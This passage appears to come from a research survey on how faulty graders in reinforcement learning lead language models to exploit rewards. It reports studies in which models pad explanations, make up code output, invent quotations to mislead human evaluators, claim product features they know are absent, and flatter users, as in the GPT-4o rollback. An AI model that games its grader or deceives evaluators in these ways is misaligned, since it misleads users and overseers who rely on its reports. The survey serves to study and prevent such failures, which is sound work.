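Egashira and colleagues distinguish three effects of grader error on training. In a delay, accuracy rises more slowly but ends near that of the clean run. In a plateau, it stops rising too early, and in a collapse, it falls during training. Random errors and systematic false negatives mostly caused delays. However, when the grader randomly rejected half of OLMo3-7B's right answers, the model was still 13.5 points behind the clean run after 500 steps, so that run fits the definition of a delay only loosely. Systematic false positives caused plateaus and collapses.

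Training plateaued when the grader accepted near misses because almost every wrong answer was earning reward by about step 50. Most groups then had identical scores and produced no update.

The two trigger words led to different behavior. When the trigger was "Certainly", the model began with that word and then worked through the sum much as before, so most of its answers were right. When the trigger was "python", the model wrote Python code instead of doing the arithmetic step by step. It couldn't run the code, so it made up the output. For the sum above, it reported about −33.05, but the correct answer is 79.637.

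The theory of random errors can't explain this collapse. J can't fall below zero when a grader accepts every right answer, so Rad and colleagues' equation predicts slow learning or, at worst, none. But both models lost nearly all of their initial ability.

These patterns held over three random seeds, with two other training algorithms, and in a shorter run with a 32-billion-parameter OLMo3. But Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which had already learned to follow instructions, never wrote "python" during training, so that trigger had no effect. Accepting near misses made it collapse at all but the smallest tolerance, whereas the other models only plateaued.

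Some errors are also hard to trigger. When the grader accepted wrong answers only if the output's length was in a certain range, the false-positive rate mostly stayed below 30%, and most runs showed only a delay. The range around 300 did more damage, probably because outputs settle at about that length under clean training.

### Conditional advantage

Whether a trigger causes a plateau or a collapse depends on how accurate the outputs containing it are. Let a_T be the accuracy of outputs with the trigger and a_U the accuracy of outputs without it. The faulty grader gives every output with the trigger a score of 1, while the others earn a_U on average. The trigger's reward gap is therefore

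D = 1 − a_U

This is positive as long as the model still makes mistakes without the trigger, even if outputs with the trigger are always wrong. If the trigger spreads to every output, accuracy ends up at a_T. Every output then scores 1, so the scores can't raise a_T or stop it from falling.

Egashira and colleagues measure how closely a trigger correlates with right answers by its conditional advantage, which is the average advantage that outputs containing it would get from a perfect grader. In a group of four right and four wrong outputs, group normalisation gives each right output an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1. If two of the eight outputs contain the trigger, its conditional advantage is +1 when both are right, 0 when only one is, and −1 when neither is.

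To test whether this predicts the outcome, they used three-word phrases as triggers. They selected phrases that appeared in 5% to 15% of the untrained OLMo3-7B's outputs and trained a separate model for each of 51 phrases. They describe four of these runs in detail:

| Trigger phrase | Conditional advantage | Initial frequency | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 0.27 | 12.1% | 68% |
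| "add the first" | 0.21 | 5.1% | 72% |
| "let me verify" | −0.14 | 5.9% | 89% |
| "reason step by" | −0.13 | 12.8% | 2% |

These numbers reflect modest differences in accuracy. If 20% of the outputs in every group were correct, a conditional advantage of 0.27 would mean that outputs with the trigger were correct about 31% of the time, and −0.13 would mean about 15%.

The last two phrases have nearly the same conditional advantage, but "Reason step by" was more than twice as common at the start. Its run collapsed, and the model ended up repeating its instructions without answering the question. "Let me verify" disappeared from the outputs, and that run matched clean training.

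A likely reason is that a trigger has limited time to spread, because its reward gap shrinks as the model's other answers improve. The gap is 0.8 when the model gets 20% of those answers right, but only 0.1 when it gets 90% right. For the same gap, the two-output law predicts that a trigger starting at 12.8% initially spreads about four times as fast as one starting at 5.9%. A rare trigger with a positive conditional advantage can still spread, because learning to answer correctly also makes the trigger more common.

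A result by Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, shows more generally why frequency and advantage both matter. They prove that one update changes the average level of any trait of the outputs by the covariance between the trait and the factor by which the update multiplies each output's probability. For a feature that an output either has or lacks, with share q, this becomes

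change in q = q(1 − q) × (average factor with the feature − average factor without it)

This is the Price equation from evolutionary biology. It holds whether or not the reward targets the feature, and a feature that no output has can't spread. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that a behaviour's initial frequency and average advantage under the reward together predicted how it would change during reinforcement learning better than initial frequency alone.

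*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) provides further support. The researchers biased a language-model judge by adding a bonus whenever an output had a chosen stylistic feature. Qwen3-4B learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight settings, starting between steps 68 and 478. On both datasets, exploitation began earlier when the feature had correlated with good answers in the first 60 steps. Wang and colleagues suspect that the features in the other two settings were too rare for the model to find.

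Unlike "let me verify", features that went with poor answers did eventually spread in these experiments. The scoring may explain the difference. Egashira and colleagues' triggers add nothing to the score once the answer is right, whereas Wang and colleagues' bonus is added to the score for quality, so it still raises the total when the model answers well.

In Gupta and Joshi's summary of the arithmetic results, the loss of accuracy follows conditional advantage multiplied by initial frequency. The four examples don't fit this rule. The product is highest for "to the result", but that run ended 21 points below "let me verify", whose product is negative. It makes more sense to treat the two quantities separately, with frequency affecting whether the trigger spreads and conditional advantage affecting how much accuracy is left if it does.

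### False negatives and one-sided errors

If a grader's only errors are systematic false negatives, it gives 0 to all wrong answers and to right answers with a particular feature, and 1 to all other right answers. A wrong answer therefore never scores above a right one, and training favours right answers that lack the feature. The model first learns to avoid the feature and then improves at the task.

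In an extreme test of this, Egashira and colleagues had the grader reject every answer in English. At first, almost every right answer scored 0. Qwen3-1.7B then learned to answer in Chinese, and its accuracy rose. OLMo3-7B instead inserted repetitive English words that made the language detector misidentify the text. This exploit earned reward only when the answer was right.

Egashira and colleagues also tested a grader that made both kinds of error, combining the English rule with the "Certainly" trigger and letting the rejection take priority. Qwen3-1.7B was only delayed, because its Chinese answers didn't contain "Certainly", but OLMo3-7B collapsed.

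False negatives do more harm when the model can't avoid them. If a grader rejects every answer on some subject, the model learns nothing about that subject from training. Milder cases can also lower the model's final performance. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which repairing a rule-based checker's false negatives raised the final score from 51.82 to 54.46.

A grader that wrongly accepts a smaller set of answers can do more harm than one that wrongly accepts a larger set. Egashira and colleagues halved the range of the grader that accepted near misses, so that it accepted wrong answers only if they were slightly too high, or only if they were slightly too low. This grader accepted fewer wrong answers at the start, but the models trained on it ended up less accurate, especially OLMo3-7B.

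Suppose the right answer is 100 and the grader accepts anything from 90 to 110. A model whose answers vary by a few points around 100 always earns the reward, so it would gain nothing by aiming higher or lower. If the grader accepts only 100 to 110, the same model loses the reward whenever its answer falls below 100, and it would earn more by aiming for 105. Egashira and colleagues likewise suggest that one-sided errors lead a model to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

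Graders of written reports can make one-sided errors too. If a grader overlooks mild exaggeration but marks down reports that undersell the work, the model's safest strategy is to exaggerate a little.

### Optimistic graders

Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, looked for a way to tell before training which graders a model will exploit. They trained models to explain the decisions of access-control policies, which allow or block an action based on ten features, such as the user's role and the tool requested. A program can list the smallest sets of features that determine each decision, so the true quality of an explanation is computable. Explanations lose points for leaving out features that matter and for citing ones that don't.

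Two properties of each grader were measured on a set of prepared explanations. The first, selection error, is the probability that the grader prefers the worse of two explanations, with ties counting as half. It is 0 for a perfect grader and 0.5 for a coin toss. The second is the sign of the average gap between the grader's scores and the true reward. The sign is positive if the scores are higher on average, and such a grader is called optimistic.

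One optimistic grader checked only whether the cited features were enough to settle the decision, so citing extra features never lowered the score. Its selection error was 0.208. When Arunkumar and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model against this grader for 150 steps, the true reward fell from 0.731 to 0.667, while the grader's score was 0.940. With exact grading, the true reward rose to 0.838 in one run and 0.905 in another.

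The model had learned to pad its explanations. The average number of cited features rose from 6.0 to 7.5 in one run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in another. In one late example, the model cited eight features when three were enough to determine the decision. Another optimistic grader, which checked for the important features but ignored unnecessary ones, also led to padding.

High selection error alone did not produce an exploit. A grader that checked only the stated decision had a selection error of 0.504, but nearly every output got full marks and 137 of the 150 steps produced no update. The true reward fell slightly to 0.714. A language-model judge with a selection error of 0.090 and a slightly negative gap did no measurable harm, though Arunkumar and colleagues trained against it only once.

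Over 13 runs, damage grew with the product of selection error and the share of steps that produced an update. For the same value of that product, optimistic graders did 2.3 times as much damage as pessimistic ones. In the unadjusted results, however, a grader that randomly misread 30% of the features left the true reward at 0.641, lower than the 0.667 under the optimistic grader. The two graders differed more clearly in the scores a trainer would have seen. The noisy grader's scores were below the true reward, while the optimistic grader gave near-perfect scores to a model that was getting worse.

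Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the comparison in ten settings with different software and hardware, some with a different model, and found a smaller effect in the same direction. The grader that ignored padding always did worse than exact grading, by 0.017 to 0.096, compared with about 0.22 originally. In three of the ten settings, the loss was within two standard errors of zero. Optimistic graders again did more damage for the same product, but the estimated ratio of 3.2 had an interval from 1.0 to 10.5.

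Differences in numerical precision, number of trainable parameters and amount of training did not explain the smaller effect. But in one comparison, improving the starting model's ability from 0.672 to 0.764 raised the damage from 0.017 to 0.087.

The model also padded its explanations on real access-control policies it had not seen. These explanations got the highest overall score of any model tested, 0.779, even though their precision tied for the lowest. Padded explanations rarely leave out a feature that matters, and on these policies that outweighed the penalty for including superfluous features.

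### Leaky tests that did little damage

Weak program tests, which pass the same wrong program every time, are a natural source of systematic false positives. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, measured their effect on training and registered the main analyses before collecting the data. Zhang trained two copies of a small coding model on the same 250 Python problems and repeated this with five random seeds. One copy earned reward by passing the original tests, about three per problem, and the other by passing about a hundred extra tests instead.

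Over 400 steps, the copy with the original tests earned 8.37 points more reward, but on new problems it scored only 0.20 points lower. The upper confidence limit on that loss was 0.75 points, half the maximum acceptable loss of 1.5 points that Zhang had set in advance.

On problems with leaky tests, 45.9% of the programs that earned reward failed the extra tests. But over all problems, the share of rewarded programs that failed them rose only from 14.5% in the first quarter of training to 15.2% in the last. It did not grow in 800-step runs with two other models either, although one comparison was too small to rule out moderate growth. The models already wrote the same kinds of wrong program before training, and Zhang found no sign of programs designed to game the tests. Here, sampling sixteen programs per problem before training predicted well where training would reward wrong code, with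 a rank correlation of 0.80.

Part of the explanation is that a correct program and an incorrect one get the same reward if both pass, so training does not favor the incorrect one. That was also true of "Certainly" and "python", but those words worked on every question, whereas each leaky test accepts particular wrong answers to one problem.

The comparison may also understate the effect of leaky tests. Many of the apparent false positives were acceptable code that the extra tests had rejected, so the stricter grader also made errors and the two graders differed less than it seems. The models had at most 1.5 billion parameters, and a larger model might find exploits that these could not.

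Gupta and Joshi draw a similar distinction from their 58 studies, concluding that the outcome depends less on how often a grader errs than on whether the model can find and reproduce the error. Exploitable false positives lead to plateaus or collapse, while systematic errors that the model can't trigger either erode accuracy gradually or do limited harm. Whether a model finds an exploit depends partly on chance. In one study they cite, five of ten runs against the same judge collapsed.

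Their conclusion rests on a narrow set of experiments, since 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family. It is also easier to apply after training than before, because the clearest evidence that a model can exploit an error is seeing it do so. Conditional advantage and selection error are attempts to predict exploitation before training, but both require a source of correct grades.

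### Shortcut or deception

An exploit is deceptive if the reward depends on the grader believing something false. It is merely a shortcut if the grader is right about what it checks but checks the wrong thing.

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) describes a clear case of a shortcut. The task was to find a rule that explains which trains go east, such as "trains carrying a red car go east". The checker tested only whether an answer gave the right direction for each train in the example. Some models skipped the rule and listed the eastbound trains, and the checker correctly recorded that the directions matched.

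Helff and colleagues then trained two copies of a model with different checkers. The copy trained with the original checker increasingly earned reward for answers that contained no general rule. The second checker renamed the trains before testing the answer, so a list of names failed but a general rule still passed. The copy trained with it did not learn the shortcut.

In one answer, GPT-5 wrote its list in the form of a rule. Helff and colleagues suggest that training may encourage models to conceal such exploits. But a checker that tests only the directions gives an open list and a disguised one the same score, so it gives the model no incentive to disguise the list. A person or a language-model judge might mistake the disguised list for a general rule and reward it for that reason, which would make the same answer deceptive.

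The padded explanations are also shortcuts when a program scores them, because the cited features determine the decision. A wrong program that passes weak tests is a shortcut too, because the script accurately records that it passed. Tampering with the script so that it records a pass without running the tests would be deceptive.

The "python" outputs are also a shortcut, though this is less obvious because they include a made-up result of running the code. The grader rewarded the word and would have given the same reward without that falsehood. If a judge had accepted the answer because it mistook the made-up result for a real one, the text would have been deceptive, like the database assistant's false claim of success.

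An update reinforces shortcuts and deceptions in the same way, but the distinction affects which outputs can receive the reward. A keyword rule rewards one fixed feature, while a judge or a person may reward anything that makes a false claim easier to believe.

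## Graders that favour confident, agreeable or persuasive answers

People tend to give higher scores to answers that sound confident, agree with them or argue well, and reward models trained on people's preferences learn the same biases. These errors are systematic, and a model can trigger them on almost any prompt, because almost any answer can be worded more confidently. Favouring confident answers rewards deception on some prompts, though it looks harmless because confident answers are often right.

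### A bonus for confidence

Suppose a grader gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one, and an extra 0.2 for confident wording. When a user asks for the date of a treaty, the model can state a date flatly or give the date and say it isn't sure.

If the model knows the date and is right 99% of the time, the honest output is to state that date flatly, which earns 0.99 + 0.2 = 1.19 on average. Flatly stating a different date would be deceptive. It earns the same 0.2 bonus but is almost never right, so it averages about 0.21. The reward gap D is −0.98, the same as without the bonus.

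If the model's best guess is right only half the time, the honest output, which gives the date with a hedge, gets an average reward of 0.5. Stating the same date without a hedge gets 0.7. Both outputs are right equally often, so the 0.2 difference comes entirely from the bonus. By the two-output law, training will make false certainty more common on such questions, however small the bonus.

Group normalisation can make the size of a grader's bonus for confident wording irrelevant. If all the outputs in a group give the same date, some with a hedge and some without, their scores differ only by the bonus. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels its size, so a bonus of 0.002 favours the unhedged outputs as strongly as a bonus of 0.2. If the outputs give different dates and only some are right, most of the spread in scores comes from correctness, and a small bonus has little effect.

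False certainty is deceptive if the grader gives confident answers extra reward because it takes a confident tone as a sign that the answer is well supported. The grader then has a false belief about the model's evidence, even if the answer is right. The grader could offset the extra reward by checking answers and penalising confident mistakes more than hedged ones, but only where it can recognise the mistakes.

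### Assertiveness in human ratings

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested whether people overlook more errors when a text sounds sure of itself. They had several language models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, with a hidden instruction to sound either cautious and uncertain or authoritative and persuasive. Crowdworkers then marked the errors in each output, with instructions to look up facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers checked 300 of the outputs more carefully themselves. The table shows how many outputs the crowdworkers and the researchers each judged to contain a factual error, excluding refusals.

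| Style | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No style instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Hosking and colleagues found that assertive outputs had about twice as many factual errors as cautious ones, but crowdworkers reported less than a third as many. The cautious outputs tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong, which may explain why the researchers found fewer errors in them, but not why the crowdworkers found more. The researchers rated only about 60 outputs per style, and they acknowledge that their ratings aren't strictly unbiased.

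Most preference training uses an overall judgement of quality instead of a list of errors. Overall scores from a separate group of crowdworkers had a correlation of 0.68 with how assertive the outputs seemed. This doesn't show that assertiveness caused the high scores, since good answers may also sound more assertive. But in a related experiment, refusing to answer lowered the overall score far more than a factual error did. Training on such scores would reward a model for guessing instead of refusing to answer, and for sounding certain when it guesses.

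There is weak evidence that training on human preferences makes models sound more assertive. Llama 2 13B, which Meta had trained on a large amount of human preference data, sounded more assertive than the other models at the same level of perceived quality. However, this compares different models, not the same model before and after that training.

### Confidence in reward models

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, came close to isolating the bonus in the worked example. They made two copies of each response and added a line stating the writer's confidence on a scale from 0 to 10. One copy got a random number from 7 to 10 and the other a number from 0 to 3. The reward models they tested consistently scored the copy with the higher number higher, whether people had preferred or rejected the original response.

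They then trained Llama3-8B against a reward model with this bias. In one run, a quarter of the single-turn training prompts asked the model to state its confidence. After training, they measured how often a right answer came with higher stated confidence than a wrong one, counting ties as half. A score of 0.5 means that stated confidence does not help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. When the model answered without writing out its reasoning, its scores on six sets of questions fell from 0.52–0.61 to 0.50–0.52.

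The bias did clearer damage when training prompts asked for a confidence score, which the model could inflate, than when they didn't. Leng and colleagues say that ordinary training without these prompts also worsened calibration, meaning that stated confidence matched accuracy less well. But for Llama3-8B's direct answers, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy shrank on four of the six sets.

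One of their remedies changes the reward so that confidence works like a bet. Let *r* be the reward model's score for the answer with the confidence statement removed, r̄ a running average of such scores, and *c* the stated confidence from 0 to 1. The new reward is

r + 2(r − r̄)(c − 0.5)

At full confidence, this doubles the distance between the answer's score and the average, in either direction, and at zero confidence it sets the score to the average. High confidence therefore raises the score only for answers that the reward model rates above average.

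On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions, the new formula reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.222 to 0.046, while accuracy stayed at about 77%. But *r* still comes from the reward model, so if the reward model gives a wrong answer a high score, the formula rewards the model being trained for being confident in that answer.

### From a preference for agreement to a reward gap

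Agreement can distort scores in the same way as confidence. Suppose a user asks whether muscle turns into fat without exercise and says they think it does. The honest answer is no. An answer that endorses the user's mistake is called sycophantic.

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out when reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes sycophantic answers more common. They begin with a fixed reward and a KL penalty with coefficient β. The best policy then multiplies each output's starting probability by e^(r/β), where *r* is the output's reward, and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1.

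The frequency of any behaviour then changes by its covariance with the weight under the starting policy, divided by the average weight. In other words, agreement with false beliefs becomes more common if agreeing outputs have above-average weights. If the model starts out agreeing in a share *q* of its outputs, this becomes

change in q = q(1 − q) × (average weight when agreeing − average weight when correcting) / average weight

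Soubki and colleagues proved the same relationship for a single update; here it applies to the end point of training. As in the two-output law, mild training barely affects a behaviour that is rare at the start.

When the penalty is heavy, the policy moves only a little, and e^(r/β) is about 1 + r/β. The difference in weights is then about D/β, where D is the average reward for agreeing minus the average reward for correcting. So under weak optimisation, agreeing becomes more common if D is positive, as in the two-output law.

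The next step is to trace D back to the people who compared the answers. Reward models usually learn from comparisons through the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the chance of one answer beating another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(agreeing answer wins) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_agree − r_correct)))

Solving for the difference gives

r_agree − r_correct = log[P / (1 − P)]

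Shapira and colleagues average this quantity over all pairs that contain one agreeing answer and one correcting answer. If people's preferences fit the Bradley–Terry model and the reward model has learned them perfectly, the average equals D.

If raters prefer agreement in 60% of comparisons for every such pair, D is log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Suppose the model starts by agreeing 10% of the time. With a heavy penalty of β = 0.5, its odds of agreeing increase by a factor of 1.5² = 2.25, so it ends up agreeing 20% of the time. With the lighter penalty of β = 0.04, the odds increase by a factor of 1.5²⁵, or about 25,000, and it ends up agreeing more than 99.9% of the time. So if training runs to its end point under a light penalty, a mild preference among raters can produce a model that almost always agrees.

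D can be negative even when graders prefer agreement in most comparisons, because strong dislikes count for more than mild likes. Suppose 90% of agreeing answers win 60% of their comparisons, while the other 10% endorse something so dangerous that they win only 1%. Agreeing answers still win 54% of comparisons overall, but their average log-odds of winning is 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60, or about −0.09, so training would initially discourage agreement.

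Real preferences may not fit the Bradley–Terry model. Shapira and colleagues prove that D is still positive in that case if the average tilt towards agreement is large enough compared with the reward model's errors in predicting comparisons. A smaller tilt may not be enough. In a set of four answers they construct, the average log-odds favour agreement by 0.316, but the best-fitting reward model scores agreeing answers 0.066 lower on average.

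### Why rare high scores can reverse the result

Under strong optimisation, the average reward no longer reliably predicts which behaviour is favoured, because e^(r/β) grows so fast that a few very high scores can outweigh all the others. Shapira and colleagues give an example in which every agreeing answer scores 1, while corrections score 0 except for an unusually clear 1% of them, which score 3. Agreement has the higher average, 1 against 0.03, but strong enough optimisation favours corrections.

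If the model starts out agreeing half the time, a heavy penalty of β = 0.5 gives agreeing answers an average weight of 7.4 and corrections an average of 5.0, so agreement rises to about 60%. With a lighter penalty of β = 0.04, agreeing answers have a weight of e²⁵ and the rare clear corrections have a weight of e⁷⁵, so agreement almost disappears.

The two-output law does not predict this reversal if D is held constant. During training, the clear corrections replace the ordinary ones, so the average score of a correction rises from 0.03 towards 3 and D becomes negative.

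By the same arithmetic, if corrections usually score higher but a few flattering answers get exceptional scores, light optimisation reduces sycophancy and strong optimisation increases it. A developer who measured only the average scores, or stopped a test run early, could wrongly expect strong optimisation to reduce sycophancy. The calculation assumes that training samples the rare flattering answers, which it must do before it can reinforce them.

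### How often reward models favour agreement

Shapira and colleagues measured how often D is positive, using existing test questions in which the user suggests an answer or challenges the model's first reply. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses under instructions to support the user's stance and 64 under instructions to be accurate and correct mistakes. They then scored the responses with three public reward models of about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters. For each reward model, the agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts.

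They then tested whether this measurement predicted behaviour, using best-of-N, which takes N outputs from an unchanged model and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. A larger N means stronger optimisation. Larger values of N produced more sycophantic answers on prompts where agreement had scored higher, and fewer on the other prompts. The responses in this test came from a different model than those used to measure D, so the prediction carried over between models.

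The 30–40% figure may partly reflect a preference for confident answers. The instructions for agreeing responses told the model not to acknowledge that the user could be wrong, which probably made those responses more assertive. Shapira and colleagues mention this problem but did not control for length or tone. Some prompts also contain no false belief. In one example, the user asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue.

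Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever the model agrees with a false belief. They derive the smallest penalty that keeps agreement from rising above its starting level. If all answers that agree with the belief have one score and all answers that correct it have another, that penalty is D. The method is untested and requires a second grader that can recognise agreement with a false belief. They warn that a model could learn to exploit that grader's mistakes too.

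### Persuading human evaluators

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), an early human study of the problem, tested whether training against an imperfect grader also makes a model better at fooling people. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a difficult problem.

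For the stories, they trained the model with two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on general preferences between chatbot answers. For programming, a pilot study had found that people usually test a program with a few simple inputs, so the training grader accepted any program that passed the two easiest tests.

Thirty-five people experienced in reading and question answering had three minutes to judge each story answer. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. They didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after training.

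| Task and training grader | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three settings, but correctness barely improved. In the first setting, the evaluators ended up less accurate than chance. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase there doesn't come from a change in which questions it failed.

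The evaluators spent slightly longer on the programs written after training, 558 seconds compared with 540, and wrote slightly more tests, so they were not simply paying less attention. When Wen and colleagues trained models with correct grades instead, the models got better at the tasks and misled people far less often when their answers were wrong. This suggests that errors in the training grader caused much of the effect.

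The trained models' arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and used more convincing evidence, some of it made up. In one case, the model invented quotations with statistics about open-access publishing, and the evaluator cited the statistics as a reason to agree.

Incorrect programs became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated logic, so evaluators relied more on running tests. Many of these programs passed every test the evaluators wrote. One of them passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests, while the untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%.

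In the programming experiment, passing the two training tests was only a shortcut, because the grader recorded the passes accurately. It became a deception when the human evaluators relied on similar tests and wrongly concluded that the whole program was correct.

### The dispute over the story results

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code for these experiments and found two serious problems with the story task. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), but the training program cut them to fewer than 500, which left roughly 86–88% of questions unanswerable, according to a check by GPT-4o. The reward models were never given the story, so they had to score each argument on how convincing it sounded.

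When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, the model learned to choose the same option, A or B, about 98% of the time. Since it couldn't find the right answer, it could do little to raise its reward except argue better. They then gave both the model and the reward model the full story, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they used Llama 3.1 but kept the original limits on access to the story, accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the story accounts for most of the improvement.

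The second version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, includes a reply from the original team. The team argues that popular training software commonly cuts off long inputs, but this doesn't explain why a developer would train a model on questions it can't answer. The team also says it withheld the story from the reward model on purpose, to imitate people who have no time to check a long text. This argument is more reasonable, since many real graders are in that position. Chandna and colleagues point out that the original paper mentions neither restriction.

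The replication covers only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study. Nobody measured whether the model with 72% accuracy had become more persuasive when arguing for the 28% of its answers that were wrong.

Given the critique, the story results are evidence of what happens when a model usually can't know the answer and the grader can't look it up. This is the uncertain case in the worked example, where the honest output would be a hedge but the grader rewards a convincing guess. When the model could find the answer, training mostly taught it to do so.

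The programming result holds up better. The training software cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, hard-to-read code. But in the second version of the critique, Chandna and colleagues write that they would be somewhat surprised if such problems explained most of the effect.

### When the model has the facts

In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) later tested models that did have the relevant facts. Each model acted as an assistant helping people shop in a simulated marketplace. The shopper wants a product with a certain feature but can see only the prices. The assistant has private information about the cheapest product, from which it can tell that the feature is present, that it is absent, or neither.

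One study compared Llama-3-8B before and after reinforcement learning for user satisfaction. The table shows how often the assistant claimed that the product had the feature.

| Assistant's information | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Feature not mentioned | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Feature absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The first two rows match the worked example. Training changed little when the honest answer was already a confident yes, but it made false certainty four times as common when the assistant didn't know. The third result is more extreme, because the assistant had been told that the feature was missing and, after training, usually claimed that it was present.

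The odds of the claim rose about 6-fold in the first row, 21-fold in the second and 16-fold in the third, so training pushed the assistant towards saying yes in every condition. A shopper who sees only prices can't tell the three conditions apart, so a pleasing claim can earn a high rating in all of them.

Liang and colleagues also checked whether the model had become confused about the facts. They asked it multiple-choice questions and used the probability it gave to each answer as a measure of its belief. Their "Bullshit Index" is 1 minus the absolute correlation between these beliefs and the model's claims. The index is close to 0 if the model always reports its beliefs or always states the opposite, because its claims then depend on its beliefs, and close to 1 if its claims are unrelated to them.

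The index rose by 0.285 after training, as one would expect if the reward depended on what the model claimed but not on whether the claim was true.

The assistant also made true but misleading statements more often, such as praising a fund's past returns without mentioning its risks. After training, such statements reduced the value shoppers got from their purchases by nearly twice as much as before. This result is less certain than those in the table, because a language model identified the misleading statements, and people who labelled the same kinds of text agreed with each other only slightly more often than chance.

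More than 80% of the trained assistant's responses received the top satisfaction rating, a much larger share than before training. The effect was much smaller outside the marketplace. On a broader set of 2,400 scenarios, each type of misleading language that Liang and colleagues measured increased by about 8–10%.

### The GPT-4o rollback

The best-known case in a deployed product is an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it on 28 April. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model tried to please users by flattering them, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

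The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI writes that such feedback can favour agreeable answers. Its early assessment was that this signal and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Willison (2025) quotes the company's first explanation, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

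A small change in weights can have this effect. Suppose the main reward signal scores agreement with a false belief 0.2 lower than a correction, while user feedback scores it 0.5 higher. If user feedback makes up 20% of the total reward, D is 0.8 × (−0.2) + 0.2 × 0.5 = −0.06, and training reduces sycophancy. At 40%, D is +0.08, and training increases it. D changes sign at about 29%, even though the scores from each signal stay the same. These numbers are invented, since OpenAI did not publish the real weights or scores.

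OpenAI's tests before release did not catch the problem. None of the tests it used to decide on a release measured sycophancy, and its automatic evaluations looked good. It also ran an A/B test, which gives the new model to a small group of users and compares their reactions with those of other users, and the users liked the new model. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive user results. The A/B test was poorly suited to detecting sycophancy because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that had helped cause it.

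Thumbs-up ratings come from the person who wrote the prompt. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this makes models more sycophantic than independent ratings would, because a user with a mistaken belief also grades the answer that corrects it. The GPT-4o case fits the conjecture but can't confirm it, because OpenAI changed several things at once. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on user feedback has led deployed systems to mislead people, but doubt that the story experiments reveal much about standard training with paid annotators.

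## Claims the grader cannot check

A grader that isn't swayed by confidence or flattery can still reward deception if it doesn't see everything that happened. The database assistant's grader reads a report but never restarts the server, so it can judge the report sensibly and still be wrong about the database. Researchers call this partial observability. It is hard to avoid when training agents, because checking every command an agent ran takes far longer than reading its final message.

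### Scoring a belief

In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out what a model learns from a grader that sees only part of what happened. Let G be the true return, meaning how good the whole episode was. The grader can't score G directly, so it forms a belief about what probably happened, given what it saw, and its score, G_obs, is the average return under that belief.

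If people choose between outputs according to G_obs, a reward model trained on enough of their choices will recover G_obs up to a constant that doesn't affect training. Reinforcement learning then maximises the average of G_obs instead of G.

The grader can be wrong in two directions:

- overestimation error: E⁺ = max(0, G_obs − G)
- underestimation error: E⁻ = max(0, G − G_obs)

Lang and colleagues use the averages of these errors to define two failures, both relative to a reference policy. A policy shows deceptive inflation if its average overestimation error and average score are both higher, meaning that it looks better to the grader than it is. It shows overjustification if its average underestimation error and average true return are both lower, meaning that it gives up true return to show the grader how well it did.

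They prove that if training on G_obs misses the truly best policy, the result must show at least one of these failures relative to that policy. The proof assumes that the same events always look the same to the grader, and it is short. For any policy,

average score = average true return + average E⁺ − average E⁻

The trained policy scores higher than the best policy but has a lower true return, so either its overestimation error is higher (deceptive inflation) or its underestimation error is lower (overjustification).

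### A booking with a hidden log

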